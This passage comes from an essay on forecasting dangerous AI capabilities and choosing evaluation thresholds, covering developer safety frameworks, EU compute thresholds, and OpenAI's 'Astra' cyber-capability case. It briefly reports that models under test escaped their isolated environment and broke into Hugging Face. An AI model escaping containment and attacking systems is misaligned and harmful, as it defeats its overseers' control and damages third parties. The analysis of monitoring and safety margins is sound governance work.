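| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 | 0.60 | 35% |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 | 1.20 | 23% |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 | 1.56 | 17% |

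A longer interval between tests can be just as safe if the developer acts at a lower score. Anthropic aimed for a margin of a factor of six, larger than its testing interval of a factor of four, so that training could continue while the tests ran. Google DeepMind similarly sets the alert score for its early-warning evaluations low enough to flag a model that might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests.

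Effective compute includes gains from better methods, so these intervals can in principle account for a new training method. But the developer has to measure those gains, and if it measures only pre-training loss, it will miss the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's separate trigger for breakthroughs was a sensible safeguard, though deciding which breakthroughs were "major" required a lot of judgement.

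In the 2025 version, OpenAI tied testing mainly to releases. It observed that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training, which makes training compute a poor way to schedule tests. But OpenAI says it will also test a model during development if its forecasts justify it, and will start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that a safety decision needs an upper bound. The objection is fair, and safety margins partly address it. Adding allowances for measurement error and better tools to the measured score gives a rough upper bound if the allowances are large enough.

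By November 2026, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. These reviews apply regardless of the training recipe. But a model's abilities can increase a lot during research, so the developer still needs a schedule of tests for that stage.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and this third version centres on published risk reports and a safety roadmap. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Anthropic also withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. An alert score gives less protection, however, if the developer may continue training after a model reaches it.

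### Forecasts under the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers that sign it to sort models into risk tiers and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions. METR (2025) wrote these companies a sample framework with a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". A developer who extrapolated from a scaling ladder would have to state there that the forecast assumes an unchanged training recipe.

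OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the document the company prepared under the code. Its top tier for hacking closely matches the Critical threshold, but the summary gives no date for reaching that tier. The full version may contain an estimate.

OpenAI also says it will decide every six months whether to update its risk report on its most capable models, and may run lighter tests when it updates a model or suspects that the risk has changed. Without those tests, six months would be a long gap, because at the rate in the earlier example a score would rise from 30% to 51% in that time.

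The summary also describes a safety margin. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This margin covers uncertainty about the model just tested, but not improvements before the next test.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legal thresholds based on training compute also depend on the training paradigm staying the same. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

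*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why compute was convenient for regulators. Large pre-training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators could see which companies were scaling up. They could also use scaling laws to predict roughly what to expect from each run. This let them prepare for new risks and place duties on a few rich companies without burdening users.

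Caputo argued that this arrangement fails if progress comes from something other than training compute. The AI Act counts the "cumulative compute" used for training, and regulators would have to interpret that phrase broadly to cover a model that improves by using more compute when it answers. If more companies can reach the frontier, regulators will also struggle to keep track of them. US export controls on chips would also matter less if better methods or data became the main source of progress.

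Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also classify a model based on its abilities. But Caputo expected regulators to rely mainly on the compute figure, because they can't evaluate every model that might qualify.

He based his case partly on reports from the previous few months that returns from larger pre-training runs had begun to diminish. That claim was doubtful, because GPT-4.5 seems to have improved about as much as its compute would predict. But his main argument depends only on there being a second source of progress, which reasoning models provided. With a tenfold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could do as well on mathematics and science tests as an older model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, yet fall below the EU threshold.

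Ordinary progress also makes a fixed threshold out of date. If better methods triple effective compute each year, after two years lawmakers would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁵ to about 10²⁴ FLOP to cover the same level of ability. The lower threshold would also cover many smaller developers.

There is still a good case for using compute as a first filter, as *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends. The figure is available before any test and is easy to calculate. If crossing the threshold leads only to closer testing, a false alarm does fairly little harm. Regulators can therefore set the threshold low and use test results to decide on stricter duties. They would still need another trigger, such as a test score, for dangerous models below the threshold.

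Compute may also become a better guide to capability again. Caputo expected developers to look for new ways to use compute to make models more capable, such as longer reasoning or training data written by other models. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose even though it probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run. A filter based on a company's total compute would be less affected by such shifts than one based on a single run, though it would still miss a small developer that uses compute efficiently.

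### The predictions OpenAI planned to register

After its successful forecasts for GPT-4, OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for various abilities before training large models. It doesn't appear to have published any since. Under the framework it issued that December, a team would forecast changes in risk and send monthly reports to the company's safety advisers, leaders and board. Such forecasts could help OpenAI prepare, but outsiders can't check their accuracy.

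In late 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss in nats per token, so a loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4 and a loss of 1.9 gives 6.7. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. It proposed using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set industry-wide capability thresholds that developers could cross only after demonstrating adequate safeguards.

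One advantage of a perplexity threshold over a compute threshold is that it accounts for more efficient pre-training, which lowers perplexity. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between developers. OpenAI measured perplexity on its own internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify the figures.

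The published record is also about models that already exist. To fulfil the 2023 plan, OpenAI would have to state the test, the level of elicitation, and a predicted score with an interval before training. If it worried about revealing its plans, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prediction and release the text later, so that anyone could confirm the prediction hadn't changed.

### Whether anyone forecast Astra's rating

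OpenAI's 2023 framework included an imaginary case much like Astra's. In it, staff discover a better prompting technique, update their scaling estimates, and project that a model will reach the Critical cyber level in six months, when its training ends. The company then stops developing the model until it has safeguards.

OpenAI warned the public about Astra after testing it. It based its announcement of 7 August 2026 on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days, and mentioned no earlier forecast. The governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May gave no date either. There seems to have been no public forecast that an OpenAI model would reach Critical that summer.

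In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quoted critics from two AI safety groups who thought this met the Critical definition. They were judging an attack that had already happened, and OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

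OpenAI may have had a private forecast, but its policy for Critical models was unfinished. In 2025, it had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. Under the framework, OpenAI would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August, eleven days after the Astra announcement, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI had given earlier notice for biology, publicly describing its preparations in June 2025 as its models approached the High level.

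A useful forecast for Astra would have been difficult but not hopeless. In February 2026, only six months before the announcement, OpenAI had released the first model it treated as High for hacking. AISI's trends also showed hacking ability growing quickly. But the Critical threshold is a written description of what a model can do to well-defended systems, so a forecaster would first have had to choose a test score to represent it. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" of this kind to judge finished models.

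The choice of test matters too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws. It also had experts direct Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Even a perfect forecast of the ExploitBench score might not have shown whether Astra would succeed in those harder trials.

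Because nobody published a forecast, the Astra case can't show whether the forecasting methods would have worked.

### A gradual rise in score can bring sudden danger

Even an accurate forecast of a smooth rise in score can leave a developer unprepared, because the danger may rise much faster. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps that must all succeed, and a test measures how often the model completes a single step. An attacker uses the model against 50 similar targets and needs to break into only one. If p is the chance of completing a step, the chance of at least one success is

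1 − (1 − p²⁰)⁵⁰

if all the steps and attempts are independent.

| Score on single steps | Chance of completing one attack | Chance of breaking into at least one of 50 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 4% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 44% |
| 90% | 12% | 99.8% |

The score rises by ten points with each row, while the attacker's chance of success goes from almost zero to near certainty. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the log-odds of completing a step, going from the first row to the last takes about eight times as much compute. Raising the score from 70% to 90% takes less than five times as much.

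Real attacks would not follow this formula exactly. A model that can't do one particular step would fail against every target, however often it tried. A model that detects its mistakes and tries again would succeed more often than the formula predicts.

The danger also depends on who is using the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a particular harm as feasible once an attacker's resources and skills reach a certain level. A government or criminal group may already have most of what it needs, so a model that supplies the one missing skill suddenly makes the harm possible. The same model may make little difference to a novice who also lacks money, equipment or access.

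A model can carry out most of the steps in hacking itself because the whole operation happens on computers, but biology still requires physical work. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether people completed multi-stage work. A forecast of scores on written biology tests could therefore overstate the immediate danger from novices, and be of little use for judging the danger from an experienced laboratory that needs help with only one step.

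The developer should therefore choose the alert score by working backwards from the attack. Suppose it wants to act before the chance of breaking into at least one of the 50 targets exceeds 4%, which corresponds to a score of 70% on single steps. If it tests after every doubling of compute, the log-odds of success on a single step can rise by 0.60 between tests, so the alert score has to be 56%. At that score, the chance of breaking into any of the targets is only about 1 in 2,000.
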